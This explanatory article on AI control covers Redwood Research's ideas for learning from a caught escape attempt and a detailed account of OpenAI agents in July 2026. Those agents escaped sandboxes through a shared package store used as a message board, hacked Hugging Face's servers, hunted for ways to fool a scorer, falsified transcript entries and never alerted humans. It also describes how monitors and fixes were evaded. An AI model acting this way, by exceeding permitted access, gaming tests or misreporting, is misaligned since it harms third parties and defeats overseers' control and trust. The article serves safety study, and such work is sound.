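# Learning from a single caught escape attempt by a misaligned AI

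## What counts as catching an escape attempt, and why one catch matters

Few-shot catastrophe prevention is the problem of using one or a few caught escape attempts by an AI system to make its later attempts less likely to succeed. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris named it in January 2024 in *Catching AIs red-handed*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. The problem is part of AI control, which studies safeguards that hold even if an AI system works against them. Alignment research instead aims to build systems that do not work against their developers.

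### The setting

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt described the situation they plan for. An AI company uses its most capable model as a researcher and programmer. It runs many instances of the model, each a copy with its own task and context, which together do far more work than the company's staff. They write code, run it, read the results and decide what to try next.

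The work runs on separate machines. An inference server holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and only turns queries into responses. Development machines run the code. An orchestrating program passes each action the model proposes to the development machines, and a monitor can inspect the action before it takes effect. In the simplest arrangement, the monitor is a weaker model, which the developer trusts because it is too limited to plot anything. When the monitor flags an action, a person reviews it and can refuse to run the command, pause other instances, or escalate until the company shuts the model down. Human attention is scarce, so people review only a small share of actions, which Greenblatt roughly puts at 0.1%.

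An older proposal, "boxing", restricted what an AI could access. But the instances in this setting need broad access to be useful, and Shlegeris thought that a model with the permissions of an employee at a large AI company would probably succeed if it tried to copy out its own weights.

The standard example of an escape is an AI copying out its weights, but Redwood Research uses the word loosely, to include hacking the data centre and other bad outcomes that are hard to reverse. An escape attempt is a deliberate attempt to bring about any of these. Losing the weights is not a catastrophe in itself. Shlegeris told Filan that he focused on it because computer security engineers pick a property that must always hold and build their case for safety on it. He expected that if the AIs stayed under the company's control and were not wildly superhuman, it would be fairly easy to argue that they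 could do nothing egregious. Greenblatt was less sure, because an AI can also sabotage safety-critical work without escaping.

These researchers worry about scheming, which Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by a system that hides its true capabilities and objectives. In his talk *AI Control*, Shlegeris (2024) put more stress on power, describing misaligned, power-seeking systems with a long-term goal that conflicts with human interests. Both descriptions cover an AI that deliberately subverts safety measures for aims its developer does not share, which is the sense that matters for an escape attempt.

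Milder behaviour of this kind already occurs in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched 183,420 transcripts posted on X and counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with the monthly number rising 4.9-fold over the period. They counted anything "scheming-related", including misbehaviour without concealment. They found no catastrophic case, though their collection ended four months before OpenAI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In some incidents, coding agents bypassed a safeguard against deleting files and destroyed important ones. A posted screenshot shows that something went wrong, but it seldom lets anyone rerun the same model on the same input, which a developer needs to do to establish a catch.

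### The test for a catch

Loosely speaking, a developer has caught its model when it sees the model take actions that are strong direct evidence of scheming. In an example from Redwood Research, one instance of the model, working as a programmer, plants a flaw in security-critical software. A second instance reviews the code and deliberately avoids writing tests that would expose the flaw. A third uses the flaw to try to get full administrative access to a computer in the data centre. Once investigators have found one of these acts, they can probably find the others easily.

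Under the strict definition, a developer has caught its model if the developer can find inputs on which the model takes catastrophic actions far more often than it would if it were not purposefully looking for chances to take them. Suppose a model with no such purpose would send its weights to an outside server by accident once in a million runs, and the deployed model does so in 30 of 100 reruns from the same starting point. That is too often to be an accident. The developer can measure the deployed model's rate by rerunning it, but has to judge how often a model with no such purpose would do the same, so the reliability of the conclusion depends on that judgement.

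Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore want developers to arrange their safeguards so that escaping requires a model to do something that nobody does by mistake. They think this is feasible for escapes that depend on a few drastic actions. It is harder when harm builds up from many small choices, as when a model slowly gains influence over its surroundings. No single choice then proves anything, so any evidence must come from the choices taken together.

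The tested model also has to be the one the developer has deployed or is about to deploy. Catching a different model with the same kind of training could still persuade a company to stop, or convince outsiders that the danger is real. But most technical uses of a catch need the model that made the attempt, because the developer will keep running that model's weights.

Much worrying evidence falls short of this standard. Researchers can deliberately train a model to scheme and study it, but that tells them little for certain about the model in use. They may find signs of bad intent in a model's internals without finding an input on which it misbehaves. A search may find a string of random characters that triggers terrible behaviour, without showing whether the string revealed an existing plan or created one. In Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Shlegeris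 adds a case in which testers somehow make a model believe that its safeguards go down for maintenance every Sunday, and it tries to escape as soon as it believes it is Sunday. The attempt is alarming, but it isn't representative of how the model would try to escape in normal use.

Shlegeris prefers caught actions to all of these because a scheming model that intends to attack must at some point act differently from an honest one, but is not guaranteed to show the other signs. He also expects that people outside the safety team will find a caught act easier to understand and harder to dismiss.

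Even a firm catch establishes only that the model acted on purpose, not what its purpose was. Redwood Research concedes that the purpose could be something other than scheming, such as a habit of chasing reward from training. Greenblatt and Shlegeris consider the plausible alternatives to scheming bad enough to take seriously. They want a developer to be extremely confident before declaring a catch, and they expect this to require a huge investigation, built up from smaller ones, possibly with the company's AI systems switched off in the meantime.

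### How an attempt can end

An escape attempt can succeed, fail because the developer catches it, or fail without anyone noticing. The last possibility is easy to overlook, and Redwood Research describes two ways it can happen.

An escape attempt may need several instances of the AI that hold different information. A later instance may not notice what an earlier one began, or may judge, from information only it has, that the timing is bad. If it then carries on with its assigned task and reports nothing, the attempt ends.

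Safeguards can also stop an attempt without drawing attention to it. Some control systems discard any action whose suspicion score passes a low threshold and have the model generate another, but send an action to a human only if its score passes a much higher threshold. An attempt that scores between the two is discarded without anyone reading it. A human reviewer can have the same effect by asking for a less suspicious way of doing the job and not investigating further.

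An unnoticed failure still averts harm, and it buys time until the deployment ends or the developer does catch something. It gives the developer no example to work with, however, and it leaves the AI free to try again. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), give a formula for what this costs. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it. If attempts are independent, the chance that the AI succeeds before its first catch is

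s / (s + c).

Unnoticed failures drop out of the formula because each one leaves both sides where they started. With s at 1% and c at 99%, the AI has a 1% chance of getting out before anyone catches it. If s stays at 1% but c falls to 49%, so that half of all attempts fail unnoticed, the chance rises to 2%. The real chance could be higher. *Safety Cases* points out that attempts are not independent, since an AI that fails without getting caught may learn about the safeguards and do better next time.

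### What a catch changes

People who worry about AI catastrophe often observe that safeguards need to fail only once, at a bad moment, for the damage to be permanent. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's main claim is that the AI faces a similar problem, because each escape attempt could get it caught, and getting caught lowers its chances from then on. Joe Carlsmith touched on this earlier in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He thought a model with little tolerance for getting caught would struggle to verify that the right moment had come, and that catching real schemers "making a break for it" would help both research and advocacy.

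Redwood Research lists eight uses for a caught attempt. The developer can produce variants of the attempt (which Redwood calls "proliferation"), question the model and experiment on it, check which safeguards worked, and shift its defences towards the routes the model chose. The developer can also make the model believe an escape is under way to see abilities the model had held back, train monitors on the few examples, search old records with the improved monitors, and test whether models with different training would join in.

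The value of a catch depends on how much it lowers the next attempt's chance of success. Greenblatt and Shlegeris consider a case in which safeguards catch 99% of attempts and the other 1% succeed. If nothing changes after a catch and the AI makes 100 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the AI has about a 63% chance of escaping. If the developer instead learns enough from each catch to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the successive chances are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the AI's total chance of escaping stays below 2% however many attempts it makes.

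The same calculation gives the values in between:

| Drop in the chance of success after each catch, relative to the attempt before | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | about 10% |
| One sixth | about 6% |
| One half | about 2% |

Even modest learning removes most of the risk. A developer that cuts the odds by only a tenth after each catch ends up with about a 10% chance of an escape.

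Greenblatt and Shlegeris assumed the halving for illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate on a scheming model. In Redwood Research's post on continued deployment, Shlegeris later guessed that using a known schemer with much the same safeguards adds one to five times the risk the developer ran before the first catch. In the simple model behind the table, adding an equal amount of risk corresponds to halving the odds with each catch, and adding five times as much corresponds to cutting them by a sixth. His guess therefore allows for much slower learning than in the example.

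The table's figures also depend on every failed attempt being caught. If half of all attempts fail unseen and the developer learns nothing from them, the AI gets an average of two tries per catch instead of one, and the 2% becomes about 4%.

About half of the 2% comes from the very first attempt, when the developer has no example to learn from. Nothing the developer does later can reduce that part. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore advise most safety researchers to focus on the period before the first catch, and to count a plan as good if a scheming model either causes no catastrophe or gets caught before it can cause one.

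### Stopping the model, and starting again

The simplest response to a catch is to stop using the model. Greenblatt told Filan that this was the baseline, and that the company should also tell the world, since other companies are probably running AI systems in a similar state. Redwood Research urges developers to commit to a shutdown in advance, because they may have to act fast and many people inside and outside the company will oppose it. Customer contracts may penalise the company for downtime, so Redwood suggests adding a clause that lets the company withdraw the model if it finds evidence of an escape attempt.

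Greenblatt and Shlegeris think deploying a model under such a plan can be reasonable when the company considers scheming unlikely, for example because it started with a 25% estimate and its tests lowered that to 10%. The company would then build good detection and put off the larger task of learning to work safely with a known schemer.

Shlegeris doubts that companies will stop. In Redwood Research's later post, he says continuing could be justified if the model's work would sharply reduce the danger from other developers' systems. He thinks the company should at least disclose the catch publicly and halt virtually all use of that model and of every model at least as capable. Even if the company believes it has found and fixed the cause, he thinks it should resume only if an independent group of safety experts judges that redeployment is the company's best way to reduce risk. He does not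 expect companies to be that responsible.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires, mechanisms that test an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down at signs of dangerous activity. A summary of the chapter from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, distinguishes tripwires for behaviour such as an attempt to breach containment, for unexpected abilities, and for suspicious changes in the system's internal processing. After a shutdown, Bostrom expected the developers to study the recordings and make changes before they restarted the system. He warned that impatient managers might instead switch it straight back on, or make a token change that stops the tripwire from firing again. In either case they would gain nothing from the shutdown, even if the tripwire worked perfectly.

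A caught attempt gives the developer a way to test whether a fix worked, which is why Greenblatt and Shlegeris think their methods matter even if the developer stops deploying the model. If the developer looks for the cause, trains a new model with a fix, and deploys it, Shlegeris estimates offhand that a reasonable observer should still put the chance that the new model is scheming at around 60%. To get better evidence, the developer can put the new model in the old one's position partway through the recorded attempt and see whether it continues. The attempt has to be kept out of the new model's training data, or the model may recognise the test. The old model also stays available for study, because by "stop deploying" Shlegeris means restricting access to a few people who know not to trust it.

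Most of these methods need people who can at least partly understand what the AI did. A reviewer who cannot tell a sabotaged program from a sound one cannot recognise an attempt, make variants of it, or label examples for a monitor. Redwood Research accepts that the methods will therefore fail for vastly superhuman systems, as will control itself. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, raises the related objection that tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, without offering a safe way to use one. This may be too pessimistic, according to the notes, since a restrained system might still help its developers reach a more stable position. Greenblatt and Shlegeris have in mind nearer systems with roughly human abilities, whose actions a human investigator might still be able to follow.

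## Reconstructing the attempt from the record

A developer that suspects an escape attempt must first preserve the evidence. The logs record what each instance read, wrote and ran. With the model's weights, prompts and computing environment, the developer can put the same model back in the same position and see how often it repeats the act, as the strict test for a catch requires. Once this evidence is safe, investigators can work out which instance did what, and in what order.

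Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the attempt. Responders want to wipe compromised machines, delete stolen files and lock the model away, and any of these steps can deprive investigators of evidence. OpenAI faced this conflict in July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Two long reports on the case appeared on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The other is OpenAI's own technical report, which has more about the company's response and the model's training. Both reports use "agent" to mean an instance that has tools and a task to complete.

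The agents had left their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to hold them, and broken into another company's servers before OpenAI noticed. As far as the record shows, they were trying to cheat on a test and had no plan to escape permanently. OpenAI had found strong evidence of an earlier break-out the week before and believed it had fixed the problem.

### The catch that did not suffice

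The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network and that many sandboxes shared. According to OpenAI, the trouble began during training, with tasks that were accidentally impossible. On May 12, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own, turning the store into a message board.

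By May 26 agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. On June 26 agents taking a security test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

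The agents kept their access for another week. Late on July 4 their heavy traffic caused an Artifactory outage, and on July 5 responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and plug-ins that could run commands. Agents would not set all of this up by mistake, so OpenAI now had strong direct evidence that they were deliberately breaking out. The company took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6 it started a rebuilt service without the old messages. OpenAI also blocked the route agents had used to become administrators and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. Tests restarted on July 7.

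The fix worked for about a day. Shortly after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), an agent reached a public website. By 16:01 that day, agents were again leaving each other messages in Artifactory, by a different route.

OpenAI had repaired the software but had not changed the model's behaviour. The internal research model behind most of the later attack had trained during the weeks when the first board was running and Artifactory gave access to the internet. OpenAI later reviewed one of this model's training runs and found that agents had probed forbidden infrastructure more often as training went on, and that their more serious unauthorised exchanges had risen sharply. Some of this behaviour had earned reward. Erasing the messages could not undo what the model had learned, and a model that had learned to look for ways out was likely to find another. A small trial on the rebuilt service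 might have exposed the problem before OpenAI launched the full set of tests.

Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident response. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI concedes that its existence and significance "were not apparent" to those leaders in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI replies that some early signals could have prompted a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". That excuses only part of the failure, because by July 5 the company already knew that its agents had taken over a shared service.

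### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI restarted its tests with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep fully isolated from one another. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack were instances of the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, running with reduced safeguards.

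Many of the tasks had no proper solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the given flaw. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI counted 198 that no model had ever solved in its tests. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

One of the agents with an impossible task named itself PHASEONE10841. After hours of work, it concluded that the flaw it was working on could never yield the flag. It had noticed other agents fetching software through the same service, so at about 23:00 on July 8 it started a message board there with a request for ideas. It did not know that a smaller board had started some hours earlier. PHASEONE10841's board soon became the main one, and within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it.

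The agents quickly worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They held the flags back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, but OpenAI was not running one. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags they had computed.

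The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. The main events, from the two reports, were these:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 finds a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain clues, and posts about it on the board |
| July 10, 09:41 | An agent called 38148c finds leaked Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| July 11, 04:38 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to return private data, including credentials for internal systems |
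| July 11, 16:07 | An agent called JAN183411 runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| July 12, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the incident at Hugging Face |

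About 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that over 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

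Nobody has explained why so many agents stopped at once on July 12. The investigators' AI tools ranked eleven agents as the main coordinators, and all eleven had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the runs. If so, the attack ended partly by luck, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

The transcripts leave little doubt that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. One noted in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part, but that was rare. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

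The agents' aim is less clear, and the two reports differ on it. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, and Fortune (2026) had reported much the same in July. Wijk and colleagues think that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI tools classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the peak, and 97 mentioned the scorer. But 89 also mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely. The stated reasons overlap too much to settle the question, and separating the two motives would require experiments on the model.

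### How the agents organised themselves

The agents developed working habits on the board within days. Nearly all their messages began with "zz". The tool they used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. The prefix later let investigators separate 1.2 million message entries from about 19 million others in the same storage area. Most of the 1.2 million were pieces of files that agents had split up to send.

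Excluding file fragments, agents sent about 37,000 messages to share information or ideas and about 19,000 to ask a question or make a request. They sent fewer to report results or coordinate work. In a typical request, an agent gave its name and task and asked another agent for its notes on a similar problem. Agents usually gave such help freely, even when it did nothing for their own task, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that used others' work without contributing.

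Some agents managed others. About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining compute budget. The reports call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and PHASEONE[big] divided the search for a way past the imagined scorer into projects and assigned them. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

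Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of any agent that ran them. PHASEONE[big] assigned several long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to take down its own target program as a test, then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to "please honor commit", arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. In its reasoning, KAM1196A eventually agreed, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the test.

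The agents also made rules for shared work. An agent could claim a task, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. Sometimes the rules restrained them. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. At other times the rules were a formality, as when an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

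On July 13 an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had sent them. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

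A board like this gives investigators a second record of the attempt, which the agents made for each other. It also makes responsibility harder to assign, because an agent that attacked Hugging Face may have been following its own plan, an assignment from another agent, or an assignment passed along through several agents. Wijk and colleagues note that some agents may have taken requests from the board as legitimate instructions, because OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in certain settings. The investigators did not test this.

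### What OpenAI preserved and what it lost

OpenAI found its first evidence of the link to Hugging Face in a saved file. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced its incident, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of July 19 concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and nothing at first tied it to Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, responders saved the contents of an outside storage account that the agents had used, then removed the files from public view. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files.

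When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace these credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account during its investigation. The programmer Simon Willison picked this moment as his favourite detail of the story (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If the responders had deleted the files without keeping a copy, OpenAI would have taken longer to discover what its agents had done.

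Investigators also have to keep evidence out of the agents' reach. The agents behind the July 19 alert included instances of a different internal model from a separate test run. They found code and key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator rights. If OpenAI had moved this material to separate storage in time, it would have preserved the evidence and kept the later agents from using it.

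OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By then agents had held administrator rights over the system for at least a day and could have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think the agents probably didn't change the record much. They saw agents try to delete messages but found no case of one succeeding. However, they had no transcripts from July 19, when the agents' powers were greatest, so they could not rule out major changes.

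The transcripts had a different kind of gap. The agents' containers sometimes reset themselves, which erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. Some transcripts also broke off early. The investigators saw almost nothing from before July 6. OpenAI had preserved the old storage but gave them only one transcript from before the rebuild.

By July 23 OpenAI had shut down everything that used the research model's family and locked down the weights, except for one version that it found and shut down on July 29. It told Wijk and colleagues that it had encrypted the main model and that even its own researchers could not use it. This protects against another break-out, but it also meant that the investigators could not put the model back at the point where an agent first found the board, or first saw the leaked credentials, and count how often it made the same choice. They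 could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model had supplied only about one in twenty of the attackers. Shlegeris's idea of stopping deployment, which leaves a few wary people with access to the model, would have kept these experiments possible.

### Matching messages to their authors

The investigators first visited OpenAI's offices for about two days, from July 29 to July 31. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This method favoured agents that did what the investigators already knew about. It could miss an agent that assigned work or recruited volunteers but never touched Hugging Face.

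To find out how much they were missing, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, excluding file fragments, and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

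On August 3, Wijk and colleagues proposed that OpenAI supply a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data because collecting more would take too long. After the check showed how large the gap was, OpenAI gathered more transcripts and invited the investigators back for a third visit on August 15 and 16.

OpenAI used a much simpler search for the new set, selecting every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the main board's address followed by the "zz" prefix. This gave 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The new and earlier sets partly overlapped, and together they gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts.

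They then drew a fresh sample of 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact action that wrote them. For six more, they could identify the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript broke off or a reset had erased the record of it. They found no author for the remaining message. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

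A short calculation supports the first figure. Suppose the agents in the set had written only 95% of the messages. The chance that a random sample of 100 would contain at most one message by some other agent is then

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 0.04.

So a result this good would be unlikely unless the true share were above 95%, provided that the six partial matches are correct.

The check begins with messages on the main board, so it cannot detect an agent that only read the board, or one that attacked Hugging Face without using it. Agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory, and sometimes through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. The investigators' searches suggested that services outside Artifactory carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

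Wijk and colleagues had been unsure whether a name on the board always meant the same agent. The fuller set also let them trace almost any message to its author, and they found that names were usually consistent, with occasional mix-ups.

To put the actions in order, the investigators had to estimate when each one happened. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not recover the times of individual actions in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid a known time and predicted it from the known times around it, and repeated this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. The worst was off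 by about nine hours, in a stretch with few known times. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were off by at most a few minutes.

That is accurate enough to show that the first successful intrusion came before agents rushed to join the attack. It may not show which of two agents had an idea first if they acted within minutes of each other, or if either acted near the start or end of its transcript.

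At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contain entries that agents deliberately falsified. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious test, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer. They found no large or subtle falsification but could not rule it out, because a good forgery is hard to detect. They argue that if agents had been that skilled, some moderately severe cases should have turned up too. A separate record of the same event is a better safeguard than this argument. Hugging Face's logs and the messages on the board came from different systems than the transcripts, so an agent would have had to falsify several records consistently to hide a major step.

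### AI analysts and their errors

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further agents. OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people, rated each example for importance, and produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

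The analysts made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. An early search for deception missed the falsified records. The investigators found those records only during the third visit, after follow-up work led them to search specifically for tampering. Even that search missed some known cases, including one by PHASEONE10841.

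The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, labeled to look harmless. The analyst's description didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the account, it suggested that the first may have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

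This bias is a particular concern because GPT-5.6 Sol was judging an attack in which instances of the same model had cooperated with other agents. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading about collusion might encourage the analysts to collude. They noticed no lies from the analysts, but were not confident that they would have caught one. Another developer's model would not have been judging copies of itself, but OpenAI would have had to show that model its confidential transcripts.

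These errors weaken some findings more than others. AI analysts also traced the messages, but each match they claimed points to a specific action in a transcript, which a person can look up. The total number of messages comes from text searches that anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of about 700 attackers depends more on judgement, because GPT-5.6 Sol decided which actions counted as part of the attack. Findings about how sophisticated, deceptive or reluctant the agents were are the least certain, because they rest on examples that the analysts chose and summarised.

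Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time they had without AI help. If an attempt involved only a handful of instances, investigators could read the transcripts themselves.

### The terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a period from June 26 to July 13. This scope excluded the use of message boards during training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, both of which OpenAI describes. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how OpenAI handled the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so the account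 of the failed fix in early July depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It let them quote 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, out of more than 100 in their private version, and they had to paraphrase others. It withheld some details of how it trained and used the research model.

The scope drew criticism in the press. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which is partly about what the company left out, says OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The formal period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later.

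METR and Redwood Research partly answer such criticism in their report. The investigators took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that an unwelcome report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They say this pressure affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their findings on the seven questions. They also consider OpenAI's openness during a live investigation an excellent precedent.

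Their answer supports the findings within the agreed scope. The message check does too, because it exposed a gap in OpenAI's first selection that the company then filled. But their answer does not address the complaint about the scope itself. A developer deciding whether to run a similar model again needs to know how the behaviour arose and how far it extends, and outsiders have only OpenAI's account of both. Developers and outside investigators could agree on the scope, the data and the limits on redaction before any incident occurs, when neither side knows which terms would favour it.

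## Finding out why the model did it

Once investigators know what the model did, they need to find out why, because the cause affects where the behaviour will appear next and what will stop it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused and only meant to make a program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

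Knowing the cause also helps the developer work out which other situations to worry about. A model that breaks out to pass an impossible test is most dangerous in other impossible tests, while one with a wider aim could break out during any task that gives it the chance.

The essay lists ten alarming behaviours that later turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, testers planted defamatory articles about the AI company Anthropic in the search results of its model Claude Opus 4.5, and the model made up different results, which looked like deception. Anthropic found that the model had taken the articles for an attempt to hijack it, and that its training had taught it to ignore such attempts. The cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often an alarming act is innocent.

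### Four explanations

The model may have made a mistake, or followed one reading of an unclear instruction. The essay calls a harmful act a mistake if the AI didn't realise it was doing harm, and misalignment if the AI knew it was going against the user's wishes.

The model may have tried to escape only so that it could cheat and pass its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to try to fool a scorer seem to be an example.

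The model may have a wider aim, such as gaining power or avoiding replacement, and the task merely gave it an opportunity. Or a scheming model may have staged a weak escape attempt as a decoy to mislead investigators.

These explanations predict different results when investigators put the model back in the same position and change one thing. Suppose an agent has to repair a data job, but a file it needs is missing. In a log it finds an administrator's password, which opens both a folder containing the file and a connection out of the sandbox. The agent uses the password, opens the connection and gets caught. On a rerun, the rate at which it uses the password should change roughly like this:

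| Explanation | Clearer instruction | File supplied, no score at stake | Way out closed, folder still open | Closer oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake or ambiguity | Falls to near zero | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Cheating to pass the task | May fall | Falls to near zero | Little change | Falls |
| Wider aim | May fall | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| Decoy | Little change | Little change | Little change | Steady or rises |

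If the model was confused, its behavior should not depend on whether anyone is watching. If it was cheating, it should go for the file whether or not the exit is open. If it was trying to leave, it should have little reason to seek the password once the exit is closed. If it was staging a decoy, it was trying to get noticed, so neither a closed exit nor a watchful reviewer should deter it.

These are tendencies, and the first column is the least reliable. A schemer may obey a clearer instruction because it would have no excuse for breaking it, so a fall in that column is weaker evidence of an honest mistake than it seems.

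### Rerunning the case

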